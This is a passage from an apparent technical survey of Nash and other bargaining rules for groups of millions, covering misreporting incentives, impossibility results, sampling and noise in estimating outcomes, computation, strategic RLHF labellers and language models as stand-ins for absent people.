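The parties negotiating the weights know whom each formula favours. Kurz and colleagues note that politicians have invoked Penrose's rule when it suited them, most notoriously Poland's president and prime minister during the Lisbon negotiations. In *Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, Merlin observes that seat numbers in the European Union roughly follow a square-root law, although governments renegotiated them at each enlargement without a fixed formula.

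Negotiators may also care more about stopping bad decisions than about passing good ones. Rablen (2018) studied the bargaining over the Lisbon voting rule and estimated that heads of government gave losses 4.4 times as much weight as gains. Leaders with such preferences design rules that make it too easy to block decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about letting future parties to a safety specification write their own bargaining rule, although imposing one from outside would also need justification.

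There is a respectable argument for giving some groups more weight than their populations warrant. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that efficient voting weights are proportional to what each group has at stake, but that groups with little reason to take part may need more. Where nobody can enforce the decisions, some groups may need a veto. If the groups differ only in population, this supports a guaranteed minimum weight for small ones. The argument for extra weight is weaker in a Nash bargain, because every party already has a veto.

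Stakes are harder to handle than populations. The outcome under the Nash rule doesn't depend on the units of utility, so a hospital with ten times as much at stake as a steelworks gains no influence from that unless someone adjusts its weight. That weight could be based on the hospital's staff, its patients or everyone who might need it, and these numbers may differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Who counts as a party

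A bloc's membership can change. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, give the example of party groups in the European Parliament, whose members can act together on one issue and separately on the next. In their model, each member of a bloc decides whether to stay or to bargain alone, and blocs count equally. They prove that if members change their minds one at a time, and only when they benefit, the process always ends in a stable arrangement.

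The stable outcome can be complete fragmentation. If 1,000 blocs of 1,000 people split a sum of money equally between blocs, a member who leaves to bargain alone gets 1/1,001 of it instead of a millionth, and the other members have the same reason to leave. Population weights remove this incentive, as long as the weight of the person who leaves is subtracted from the bloc's.

Memberships can also overlap. The European Union is a party to the United Nations climate convention alongside its member states, and a city, a trade union and a patients' association might all represent the same nurse. If each has a weight equal to its number of members, her gain enters the Nash product three times.

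Such double counting can change the outcome. Suppose 500,000 people support A and 500,000 support B, and each camp has a representative. If half of the B supporters also belong to an association with its own seat, B has a total weight of 750,000 against A's 500,000, and its probability rises from 50% to 60%.

One solution is to give each person one unit of weight to divide among their representatives. If person i assigns share sᵢᵦ to bloc b, that bloc's representative raises person i's gain to the power sᵢᵦ and multiplies the results across members. Each person's shares sum to 1, so the product across all representatives is the ordinary Nash product over individuals. People who belong to no bloc still need a representative, since otherwise their exponent is zero.

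This works only if every representative knows its members' total gains. The public bodies in Lensberg's example, such as electricity companies and universities, have many clients in common, but each knows only what those clients gain from its own service. A university that looked only at education would give enormous priority to someone who gains almost nothing from it, even if that person gains a great deal from cheap electricity. The bodies therefore have to exchange information about their shared clients, or one body has to record each person's total gains.

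## Incentives to misreport as the number of parties grows

Every bargaining rule needs the parties' utilities, which usually only the parties know. A party can lie about the units of its utility, its attitude to risk, its ideal gain or its disagreement utility. Under the Nash rule, one lie among a million reports is often too small to matter, but a false claim that triggers a veto is as powerful in a group of a million as in a group of three.

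### Units and attitudes to risk

A party gains nothing by misreporting the scale of its utilities under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, because both are scale invariant. Under the egalitarian rule, a party can gain by understating its utilities. If the lone supporter of B in the two-camp example says that B is worth 0.1 instead of 1, the probability p of A solves p = 0.1(1 − p), and the probability of B rises from 1/2 to 10/11, however many people support A. Under the utilitarian rule, a party can gain by overstating its utilities. A lone supporter of B facing 999,999 supporters of A can make B certain by claiming that B is worth more than 999,999.

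Scale invariance doesn't prevent a party from lying about its attitude to risk. In the tariff negotiation, a candidate with utility √t gets a tariff of 1/3 under the Nash rule, but if it pretends to be risk-neutral by reporting t, it gets 1/2. Kıbrıs lists the results for several possible reports by the Union, and the candidate does better reporting t than √t against all of them.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two parties who divide a single good under the Nash rule and may report only risk-averse or risk-neutral utilities. It shows that each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other reports, so both get half.

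The proportional gain from misreporting grows with the number of parties. Suppose n parties divide one unit of money, and one of them has utility √x for a share x while the rest are risk-neutral. The Nash rule gives the risk-averse party 1/(2n − 1) if it is honest and 1/n if it claims to be risk-neutral. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives it 1/n if it claims to be risk-neutral, but an honest report gives it t², where t > 0 solves t² + (n − 1)t = 1.

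| Parties | Honest share, Nash | Honest share, Kalai–Smorodinsky | Share if it claims to be risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 |

Suppose a million parties divide a sum of money and get nothing if they disagree. One party's utility is the square root of the money it receives, but it claims to have linear utility, as the others do. This lie about doubles its share under the Nash rule and multiplies it by about a million under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of its ideal gain, the utility it would get from receiving all the money. Here that fraction is about a millionth. If the party reports honestly, it gets only about a millionth of a millionth of the money, because the square root of that amount is already a millionth of its ideal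 gain. If it claims linear utility, it gets a millionth of the money.

Equal division also depends on which preferences the arbitrator lets the parties report. In *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, Gómez (2003) lets two parties claim that they enjoy risk. If their claims are incompatible, a coin toss decides which party gets everything. Any efficient division that both prefer to the toss can then be an equilibrium. In Gómez's example, the more risk-averse party gets a third of the goods if both report honestly, but anything from a quarter to a half in equilibrium. A party that can commit to its report first can choose among the equilibria.

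### When preferences are private too

With several goods, a party can also lie about which ones it prefers, and no single report is best against everything the other might say. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that a competitive equilibrium with equal incomes is nevertheless always an equilibrium outcome when parties choose what to report, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. In this outcome, both parties have the same budget and buy what they truly like best at common prices.

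In this equilibrium, each party reports that it cares only about the total value of its goods at those prices. With two parties, both rules guarantee each at least half of its ideal gain as reported. So whatever the first party reports, the second gets goods worth at least half the total, and the first can do no better than its favourite bundle worth at most half the total.

Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to any number of parties and to any rule that is Pareto optimal and individually rational. If the parties own the goods initially, each party's budget is the value of what it owns. For a good that everyone shares, the outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each party pays its own price. With three or more parties, the converse, that equilibria with linear reports always have this form, also requires that everyone prefer having some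 of every good to having none of one of them.

If everyone lies in this way, the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules makes no difference. But a million parties would have to settle on the right prices before reporting, and the theorems do not show how they would do so. Sobel's game also has other equilibria.

### One report in a large shared decision

When the parties choose a lottery over shared options, one party's report usually has little effect on the Nash outcome. In the two-camp example, a party that switches sides changes the probability of A by 1/n.

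Exaggerating can help a party more than switching sides. Suppose the lone supporter of B gains 1 from B and 1/2 from A, while everyone else gains 1 from A and nothing from B. The supporter can overstate how much it prefers B, at the extreme by claiming that A is worth nothing to it. Under the Nash rule, an honest report makes A certain, and this extreme lie raises the supporter's true gain from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(2n). The increase is 1/6 with three parties and 1/2,000,000 with a million. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same lie raises the supporter's true gain from 0.67 to 0.75 for any number of parties.

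A single report can have more influence on the Nash outcome if the rule only just leaves some option out. Suppose there are four parties, who gain 1 from any option they like. The first likes A and B, the second only A, the third B and C, and the fourth only C. The Nash rule selects A and C with probability 1/2 each, so the first party's expected gain is 1/2. If it claims to like only B, the probabilities of A, B and C become 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, and its expected gain rises to 5/8. It still benefits from A, which keeps a positive probability because the second party likes it. With 250,000 parties of each kind, the same lie by one party of the first kind raises its expected gain from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The advantage here shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of parties. At n = 1,000,000 it is about 500 times as large as 1/n, but it still approaches zero as n grows.

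In 2021, Florian Brandl and colleagues proved that when parties either like or dislike each option, no rule can be efficient, be strategy-proof (meaning that no party can ever gain by misreporting) and guarantee every party some chance of an option it likes. The Nash rule is efficient and guarantees that chance, so a party can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish proposed a weaker standard, strategy-proofness in the large. It requires that the benefit from lying become negligible as the number of parties grows, provided a party regards the others' reports as independent random draws in which every possible report has some chance of appearing. A procedure can meet this standard and still produce bad outcomes, because the standard concerns only the benefit of one more lie, not the effect of many people lying. For example, if the possible reports include extreme claims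 of harm, then in a large enough group somebody else has almost certainly made one already, so one more changes nothing.

### False claims of harm

Suppose the lone supporter of B would gain 1 from B and nothing from A, but claims that A would leave them L worse off than disagreement. If A is chosen with probability p, their claimed gain is (1 − p) − Lp, or 1 − (1 + L)p. Their veto therefore limits p to 1/(1 + L), as it would if the harm were real, however large the group is. The Nash rule maximises (n − 1) log p + log(1 − (1 + L)p), which gives p = (n − 1)/(n(1 + L)). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone half of their ideal gain, so p = 1/(2(1 + L)). The egalitarian rule sets p equal to 1 − (1 + L)p, so p = 1/(2 + L).

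| Claimed loss L | Probability of B, Nash, 3 parties | Nash, 1,000,000 parties | Kalai–Smorodinsky, any number | Egalitarian, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The final outcomes are similar under all three rules, but in a large group the incentive to lie is by far the strongest under the Nash rule, because an honest party gets almost nothing. With a million parties, one that falsely claims a loss from A only as large as its gain from B raises the probability of B from one in a million to one half. The rule provides no way to distinguish this party from one that A would really harm.

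If parties on both sides try this, they may prevent an agreement. When one party in each camp claims that the other camp's option would hurt it more than its own would help it, no lottery is acceptable to both, and everyone ends up at the disagreement point. Suppose each party makes such a claim with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. The chance of a clash is about two in a million with two parties against one, but a clash is virtually certain with 500,000 on each side.

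*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) works out how much trust people need before they forgo a veto. Suppose vetoing is worth s to a party, and an agreement is worth b, but only if nobody else vetoes. If the party believes that each of the other n − 1 parties will hold back with probability q, independently, it should hold back itself only if

b × qⁿ⁻¹ ≥ s.

If the agreement is worth twice as much as the veto, q must be at least 71% with three parties and 99.99993% with a million. Communication could help by making the parties' expectations depend on one another.

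### Why unanimous agreement fails in large groups

Side payments would solve these problems if everyone's losses were known. When losses are private and independent, the Mailath-Postlewaite theorem implies that a large group can almost never reach an efficient agreement that needs everyone's consent. This holds for any procedure in which payments between the parties must balance.

Suppose a plant would earn 0.6 per resident and harm each resident by either 1 or 0, with equal probability and independently. Only that resident knows which. With many residents, the average harm is close to 0.5, so running the plant is almost certainly efficient. Let Q be the probability that the plant runs, and let Q₁ be the probability that it runs given that a particular resident reports harm.

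A resident who suffers harm consents only if the expected compensation is at least Q₁. Unharmed residents could report harm and collect the same compensation, so an honest procedure must pay them at least Q₁ too. The plant earns 0.6Q per resident on average, so it can afford these payments only if

Q₁ ≤ 0.6Q.

A report of harm must therefore cut the plant's chance of running by at least 40%, and on average this must be true of every resident's report. In a large group, one person's report is very unlikely to decide whether the plant runs, so Q₁ nearly equals Q, and the condition fails unless both are close to zero.

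By Bayes' rule, Q₁/Q equals the average proportion of residents harmed in the cases where the plant runs, divided by the usual proportion of 1/2. So the plant can run only in cases where, on average, at most 30% of residents suffer harm, and such cases become extremely rare as the group grows.

| Residents | Chance that revenue covers the harm | Highest possible chance of an efficient yes |
|---|---|---|
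| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.007% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Less than 10 to the power −35,000 |

A mediator whose payments only have to balance on average can achieve full efficiency with three residents, but with 100 residents the plant almost never runs, although it nearly always should.

Mailath and Postlewaite also constructed an example in which it is common knowledge that approval is efficient, yet the probability of approval still goes to zero as the number of parties grows. The plant is nearly such a case. With a million residents, the chance that the total harm exceeds the revenue is below 10^−8,000, so nobody seriously doubts that the plant should run. The residents disagree only over who should receive the money, but that disagreement still prevents the plant from running.

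Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, contrasts two legal situations in which residents lie in opposite directions. If each resident has a right to clean air, residents overstate their harm to get more compensation, as Rob (1989) found in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*. If the plant has a right to pollute and the residents must pay it to stop, they understate their harm to pay less. In both cases, the risk that one resident's lie will spoil the deal shrinks as the group grows, but the money gained or saved by lying does not.

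These calculations assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studies a firm that does not rely on any particular probabilities and instead applies leximin to its own profits across all possible cases. When the firm sells a public good to many people at a constant cost per head, it provides the good with appreciable probability only if nearly all of them value it highly.

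### Possible ways out

*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden 1997) lists the conditions behind the result: private and independent values, voluntary contributions, a balanced budget and no way to exclude anyone from the benefits. Relaxing any one of these conditions can help.

People have a reason not to understate how much they value a good if a low report may exclude them from using it. Dearden shows that when the cost of the good does not depend on the number of users, an auction-like procedure with exclusion approaches full efficiency as the group grows. This suits toll roads and cable television, but not a risk limit for a whole city, because residents cannot be excluded from it.

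When residents' values are correlated, a resident who suffers from pollution has reason to think that others do too. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, showed that a mediator can use this correlation to achieve efficiency in large groups, even without fining anyone. The mediator pays compensation only if everyone reports harm, which people who are harmed consider more likely than people who are not.

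The payments must be very large, however. Suppose the proportion of residents harmed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the plant again earns 0.6 per resident. With a million residents, a harmed resident puts the chance that all the others are harmed too at about two in a million, which is a million times the chance an unharmed resident gives it. Because even this chance is so small, the mediator must promise each resident about 180,000 times the harm. The payment would also fall due exactly when the plant should not run, so there would be no revenue to cover it. Pesendorfer therefore also considers payments that must balance in every case, and finds that the plant still runs with positive probability in a large economy.

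Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, raises a deeper objection. Suppose two parties each value a public good at 0 or 1 with equal probability. If their values are independent and the good costs more than 2/3 but less than 1, they cannot provide it every time at least one of them wants it. A party that values the good at 1 would still get it half the time by reporting 0, so it pays at most 1/2 on average. Together the two contribute at most 1/2 on average, which is less than the average cost of providing the good in the three cases out of four where someone wants it. Correlation between their values can solve this problem, because bets on the other party's report reveal each party's beliefs, and those beliefs reveal its value. But if some people who don't want the good also believe that others value it highly, the bets no longer reveal who should pay.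 In a large group, the probability of providing the good then falls to zero again, even if values are highly correlated.

In the 1999 paper, Neeman proposes a default between the two legal extremes, in which the plant may produce up to some level and residents can block anything above it. A resident may then end up either receiving compensation or paying for less pollution, so the temptations to overstate and understate partly offset each other. With a suitable level, voluntary bargaining can be fully efficient. If no level achieves this, a small amount of coercion is enough. For a safety specification, this supports a moderate default limit on risk over either a ban or no limit, although it requires side payments.

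Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, point out that when nobody can refuse to take part, honesty is easy to obtain in a very large group, because one report affects neither the decision nor what the person pays. But people can still gain by lying together. Suppose a public good costs 4 per head, and 30% of people value it at 10, 40% at 3 and the rest at 0. The average value is 4.2, so the group should provide it. Everyone who values it at 3 then pays 4 for it, a net loss of 1. If they all report 0, the average falls to 3, the group doesn't provide the good, and they keep their money.

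Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that if a rule withstands coordinated misreporting, treats everyone alike and responds sensibly to higher values, it can depend only on how many people favour an outcome, not on how strongly they favour it. This is a problem for the Nash rule, whose main advantage over voting is that it uses the size of people's gains. However, voting has a drawback too. Dearden reports from Mailath and Postlewaite's analysis that when a simple majority approves a project in a very large group, paying for it means taking an extreme amount from the minority.

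Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed in 2007 to link decisions by giving each party that faces many similar ones a limited budget of reports. If a party can expect one decision in ten to harm it, it may claim harm in only ten out of 100 decisions. It then does best to save those claims for the decisions that really harm it, and the inefficiency disappears as the number of decisions grows. Setting the budget requires knowing how often each kind of harm should occur. The budget also makes claims more honest but not rarer. With a million parties whose harms are unrelated, each decision would still face about 100,000 claims, so if every claim were a veto, nothing would pass.

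### Strategic feedback to AI systems

People who compare a language model's responses for RLHF can also misreport their preferences to pull the model towards them. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing RLHF methods, including some designed for groups with different preferences, are not strategy-proof, and that a single strategic labeller can do arbitrarily large damage to total welfare. They also proved that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof method produces a model k times worse than the best possible one, where k is the number of labellers.

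A simple method already achieves this if no response is worth less than zero to anyone. The developer can draw one labeller at random and train the model on that person's preferences alone. Nobody gains by lying, and each of the k labellers has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite response, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the maximum. In the two-camp example, this random draw is also the Nash outcome. With three labellers, the method guarantees a third of the maximum total, but with a million it guarantees almost none of it.

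Kleine Buening and colleagues get better results by assuming that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately, takes the median and chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. It is approximately strategy-proof, and its output approaches the best possible model as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The median is insensitive to extreme reports, which leaves people with unusual needs poorly protected but makes the method harder to manipulate.

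## Estimating the outcome for millions from samples and noisy reports

Nobody can ask a million people for their exact utilities, so the outcome of a very large bargain has to be estimated from a sample. A thousand randomly chosen people are often enough for the Nash rule, which maximises a sum of logarithms, but not for rules that depend on the worst-off party or for checking that everyone consents.

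### Sampling for the Nash rule

Suppose we draw k people at random from a population of n and ask each of them for their gain from every option. We then choose the lottery that maximises the sample average

(log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₖ)/k,

where gᵢ is respondent i's expected gain from the lottery. For a fixed option or lottery, this is an ordinary sample average with a standard error of

(σ/√k) × √((n − k)/(n − 1)),

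where σ is the standard deviation of log gains in the population. With 1,000 respondents, the second factor is 0.995 in a city of 100,000 and 0.9995 in a population of a million, so the size of the population hardly matters. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ is 1 and the standard error is about 0.03. The sample then usually gives the population's geometric mean gain to within about 6%.

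In the two-camp example, the estimated probability of A is the share of the sample that supports A. If 60% of the population support A, a sample of 1,000 usually puts the probability within three percentage points of 0.6. Errors this small barely reduce the average log gain, because it is nearly flat around its maximum. On average, sampling error lowers the geometric mean gain by about 1/(2k), where k is the sample size, or 0.05% for a sample of 1,000.

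The formula requires log gains to have a finite variance, which gains near zero can prevent. Suppose 99% of people gain 1 and the rest gain ε. The variance is then 0.0099 × (log ε)². With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 0.04 if ε is a millionth and reaches 0.7 only if ε is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The standard error is infinite at ε = 0, so the formula works with very small gains but not with gains of zero.

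The problem is worse when the rule uses group averages that are themselves uncertain. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) gives an example with two equally weighted groups. Everyone in the first gains 1. In the second, a fraction q gain 1 and the others gain nothing, so the geometric mean of the two group averages is √q. If nobody in a sample of the second group gains, q may be 0 or just very small. The difference matters because √q can be much larger than q. When q is 0.0004, for example, √q is 0.02. Estimating √q to within 0.01 with 95% confidence can therefore take a sample of about 7,500 people, while about 300 are enough to estimate q itself that accurately when it is near zero. If the second group has only a tenth of the weight, the geometric mean is 0.2 even when q is one in ten million, and estimating it to within 0.1 can take 29 million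 reports.

### Rules that depend on extremes

Suppose 0.1% of a large population support B and everyone else supports A. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no supporters of B.

| Rule | Correct probability of A | Estimate if the sample has one B supporter | Estimate if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian, leximin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

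If the sample misses the minority, the probabilities in the Nash lottery change by only 0.001, but the B supporters get nothing. If no option harms anyone, reserving a probability of 0.001 for each option prevents this and leaves the majority only slightly worse off. Under the other rules, missing the minority raises the probability of A from one half to 1. Tripling the sample to 3,000 reduces the chance of missing the minority to 5%. But a sample would need 950,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one particular person out of a million.

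Estimates of the egalitarian outcome from a sample can be badly wrong even without a distinct minority. In the earlier example where a million people each value two options at random between 0 and 1, the egalitarian rule can guarantee everyone a gain on the order of a thousandth. A sample of 1,000 would give an estimate roughly 30 times as high, because its worst-off member is much better off than the worst-off person in the population.

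Maximin is easier to estimate when it compares the averages of a few known groups. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* gives a bound under which sampling about 1,200 people from each of ten groups is enough to estimate the worst group's average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if losses lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 groups, the bound requires about 2,100 people from each, or more than two million in total, so surveying everyone would be easier in a population of one million.

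Individual rationality also depends on extremes, whichever rule the group uses. If none of 1,000 respondents would lose from a proposal, up to 0.3% of the population (3,000 people in a million) might still lose, at 95% confidence. A survey therefore cannot establish unanimous consent. Letting anyone object after the survey would help find the people who would lose, but it would also invite false claims of harm.

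Estimated ideal points have the same problem, because a party's ideal gain depends on everyone else's veto. With two camps of 500,000 people each, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses A and B with a probability of 50% each. If one of B's supporters would lose 9 from A, that person would veto any lottery that gives A a probability above 10%. The ideal gain of each of A's 500,000 supporters then falls from 1 to 0.1, and the rule chooses A with a probability of only 5%. A sample that misses this one person gets the ideal gains of all of A's supporters wrong.

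Errors in people's answers also inflate ideal gains, because the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too high. If ten options are equally good for someone and each answer has an error with standard deviation 0.05, the highest answer is on average 0.077 too high. This raises an ideal gain of 0.1 by 77%, but an ideal gain of 1 by only 8%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would therefore give people with small ideal gains too much.

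### Noisy answers

Even honest people answer inconsistently. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) analysed a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Random variation accounted for 39% of the variance in how far individual answers lay from the average answer.

Such noise distorts the Nash rule's marginal weights, because 1/g rises more when g is too low than it falls when g is too high. If the error has standard deviation s, the expected weight is approximately

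(1/g) × (1 + s²/g²).

For a true gain of 0.1 and an error with standard deviation 0.05, the average weight is about 12.5 instead of 10, which is a quarter too high. The exact figure depends on the kind of error. If the person is equally likely to report 0.05 or 0.15, the weights are 20 and 6.7, and their average is a third too high. If errors follow a normal curve, the average weight is not finite, because some reports can be arbitrarily close to zero. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because it affects every report.

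Reports can also fall below zero. With normal errors, someone with a true gain of 0.1 reports a loss 2.3% of the time. If everyone has this gain, the chance that at least one person reports a loss is 7% for three people but 90% for 100. Vazirani gives a standard test for whether an agreement exists: find the largest t for which some outcome gives everyone a gain of at least t, and check that t is positive. With noisy reports from a large group, this test may find no agreement even when everyone would benefit.

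The usual corrections introduce biases of their own:

- **Repeating questions.** Averaging four independent answers from the same person halves the error and reduces the inflation of the weight from 25% to about 6%. Averaging across similar people reduces the noise too, but it also hides real differences between them.
- **Setting a floor.** *Fair-by-design matching* (2018) estimates people's chances of a satisfactory match from 1,000 random runs, and replaces estimates of zero with 1/1,000 before computing Nash welfare. Someone whose true chance is one in a million would then usually count as having a chance a thousand times as high. If an optimiser uses such a floor, it also has no reason to help people below it unless it can lift them above it.
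- **Dropping people who report losses.** This removes real objectors along with those who answered inaccurately.
- **Shrinking reports towards the average.** If true gains average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate for someone who reports 0.1 is about 0.12. This reduces the error across the population but understates the needs of people whose gains really are very low.

Instead of asking people, a decision-maker could try different options and observe the results. In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) measured how far the geometric mean of expected gains then falls short of what the best lottery would give. If the decision-maker sees only the results of the option it tries, the average shortfall after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/N) for N parties. Halving it takes four times as many rounds with two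 parties, eight times as many with three and 2^1,000,000 times as many with a million. They proved that no method can make the shortfall shrink faster with T, but their lower bound includes a factor of 1/N³, so it does not show that the shortfall is large for a million parties. If the decision-maker also learns what every other option would have given each party, the average shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/√T, whatever the number of parties. Asking people about all the options is therefore much more useful than asking only about the one they have experienced.

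### Limits as the population grows

For a shared lottery, the sample average of log gains approaches the population average as the sample grows. Both averages are concave in the lottery, so the lottery that maximises the sample average approaches the one that maximises the population average, provided the latter is unique and gains stay bounded away from zero.

*Continuum Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Warren, 2017) proves a limit theorem for players who are spread over a region and divide a resource that is also spread out, such as land. The resource is worth less to a player the farther away it is. As the number of players grows and their locations approach a fixed distribution, the Nash division approaches a single division, which minimises the sum of two penalties, one for giving players unequal amounts and one for giving them land that is far away. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

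More precise results exist for Fisher markets, where buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods. If all budgets are equal, the market equilibrium is the Nash division of the goods. In *Statistical Inference for Fisher Market Equilibrium*, Liao, Gao and Kroer (2022) kept the buyers fixed and sampled the goods, as when a fixed set of food banks receives unpredictable donations. They proved that the error in estimated Nash welfare shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of goods sampled, and that the distribution of the error approaches a normal curve. Prices alone are enough to compute the margin of error. If their standard deviation is half their average, a sample of 10,000 goods estimates the geometric mean of the buyers' utilities to within about 1%.

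Their error bounds grow with the number of buyers. For Nash welfare, the bound is of order √(n/t) for n buyers and t goods, ignoring logarithmic factors, so with a million buyers it becomes useful only when there are far more than a million goods. The results also do not cover how to bargain for people who have not been asked about their preferences.

When goods are sampled, observed Nash welfare is too low on average, and *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing in Fisher Markets and Paced Auctions* (2024) notes that this bias shrinks as the market grows. When people are sampled instead, the highest average log gain in the sample is too high on average, because the lottery was chosen to suit those people. An unbiased estimate of how well the lottery serves the population needs a second sample of people.

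### Computing the outcome for a million parties

Computation is the easier part. If no option leaves anyone below disagreement, a simple method finds the Nash lottery. Start with equal probabilities, and at each step replace the probability pⱼ of option j with

pⱼ × (g₁ⱼ/g₁ + g₂ⱼ/g₂ + … + gₙⱼ/gₙ)/n,

where gᵢⱼ is party i's gain from option j and gᵢ is its gain from the current lottery. Thomas Cover published this method in 1984 for choosing investments. In the two-camp example it reaches k/n in one step. The multipliers are the averages from the proportional fairness condition, so they also show when to stop. If the largest is 1.001, the average log gain is within 0.001 of its maximum. With a million people and ten options, each step takes tens of millions of simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

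The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules lead to linear programs with one constraint per party, which are also manageable when there are few options.

Dividing a million goods among a million buyers involves a trillion unknown shares, one for each pair of buyer and good. The method that Liao and colleagues analyse needs only one number per buyer, the buyer's budget divided by their utility. It gives each good to the buyer for whom this number times the good's value to them is highest.

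Goods that arrive one at a time and must be allocated immediately are harder to divide well. According to *Universal and Tight Online Algorithms for Generalized-Mean Welfare* (2021), no method can guarantee more than about 1/√n of the best possible egalitarian welfare, which is a thousandth for a million parties. The paper's guarantee for Nash welfare shrinks more slowly, as 1/(log n)³. But for a million parties (log n)³ is over 2,600, so this guarantee becomes better than 1/√n only in larger groups.

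### Asking only for directions

People may find it easier to say which way a proposal should change than to give it a numerical score. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only each party's preferred direction of change, which a mediator can estimate from yes-or-no comparisons.

They also proved that directions alone cannot always identify the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. Suppose two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (1 − x)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. Both rules choose x = 1/2. If the first party's cost is x⁴ instead, it still always wants a lower x and the second still wants a higher one, so a mediator who sees only directions cannot distinguish the two cases. But the Nash outcome moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome to about 0.62.

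Their own method adds up the parties' preferred directions, each weighted by the distance to that party's favourite outcome, and moves the proposal in the resulting direction. In this example it chooses 1/2 in both cases. When the parties are choosing a single number, the method picks the average of their favourites, however many parties there are. With 999,999 favourites at 0 and one at 1, the result is 0.000001, so a lone party has as little influence as under the Nash rule. The formula does not use the disagreement point, so the outcome can leave someone worse off than disagreement would.

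The work per step grows only in proportion to the number of parties, but the experiments involved about ten parties. In one, ten simulated investors chose a shared portfolio of up to 50 stocks, and the mediator needed more comparisons for larger portfolios. With real people, the first limit would probably be patience, since 100 comparisons at each of 50 steps would mean 5,000 questions per person.

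### Language models as stand-ins

A language model can answer any number of questions on a person's behalf. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trains models to represent absent individuals in a search for consensus. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems simulate a bargain among the people affected by a decision when asking them would take too many resources, and follow simple rules when even a simulation would. In one version, the system picks the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting a penalty for the resources the method uses.

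This formula does not work for large groups. If a million people each gain 1.01, the product is about 10^4321, and if each gains 0.99, it is about 10^−4365. The cost is therefore irrelevant in the first case and decisive in the second, even though the gains are nearly the same. The geometric mean would avoid this problem, but comparing it with a cost would still require a common unit.

The stand-ins also need to be accurate. Ahn and colleagues report the well-known result that models based on two-hour interviews and other self-reports predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But much of this kind of accuracy comes from knowing how people answer on average. In four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 2–11% of the variance in how individuals differed from the average, and predicting the average for everyone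 was more accurate. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) also finds that a low average error in predicting personality scores does not show that a model captures the individual.

The models' answers also vary too little. In three of the four datasets, their spread was only about 50–60% of the human spread. This matters a great deal for a bargain because the people who would lose are at the low end of the distribution. If gains are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 23,000 people in a million would lose. A model that gets the average right but reproduces only 60% of the spread would predict about 430.

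Fine-tuning language models on human answers raised the spread of their answers in one dataset from 63% to 93% of the human level, but made them worse at predicting which people held which views. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 there. A conventional regression on the same background records explained two to three times as much of the individual variation, although it also used other people's answers to the same question. It may therefore be better to ask a sample of people directly and use a regression to predict everyone else's gains.

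Simulated answers can still supplement real ones. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used a correction that adds two averages:

λ × (average prediction for everyone) + (average of answer − λ × prediction among those asked).

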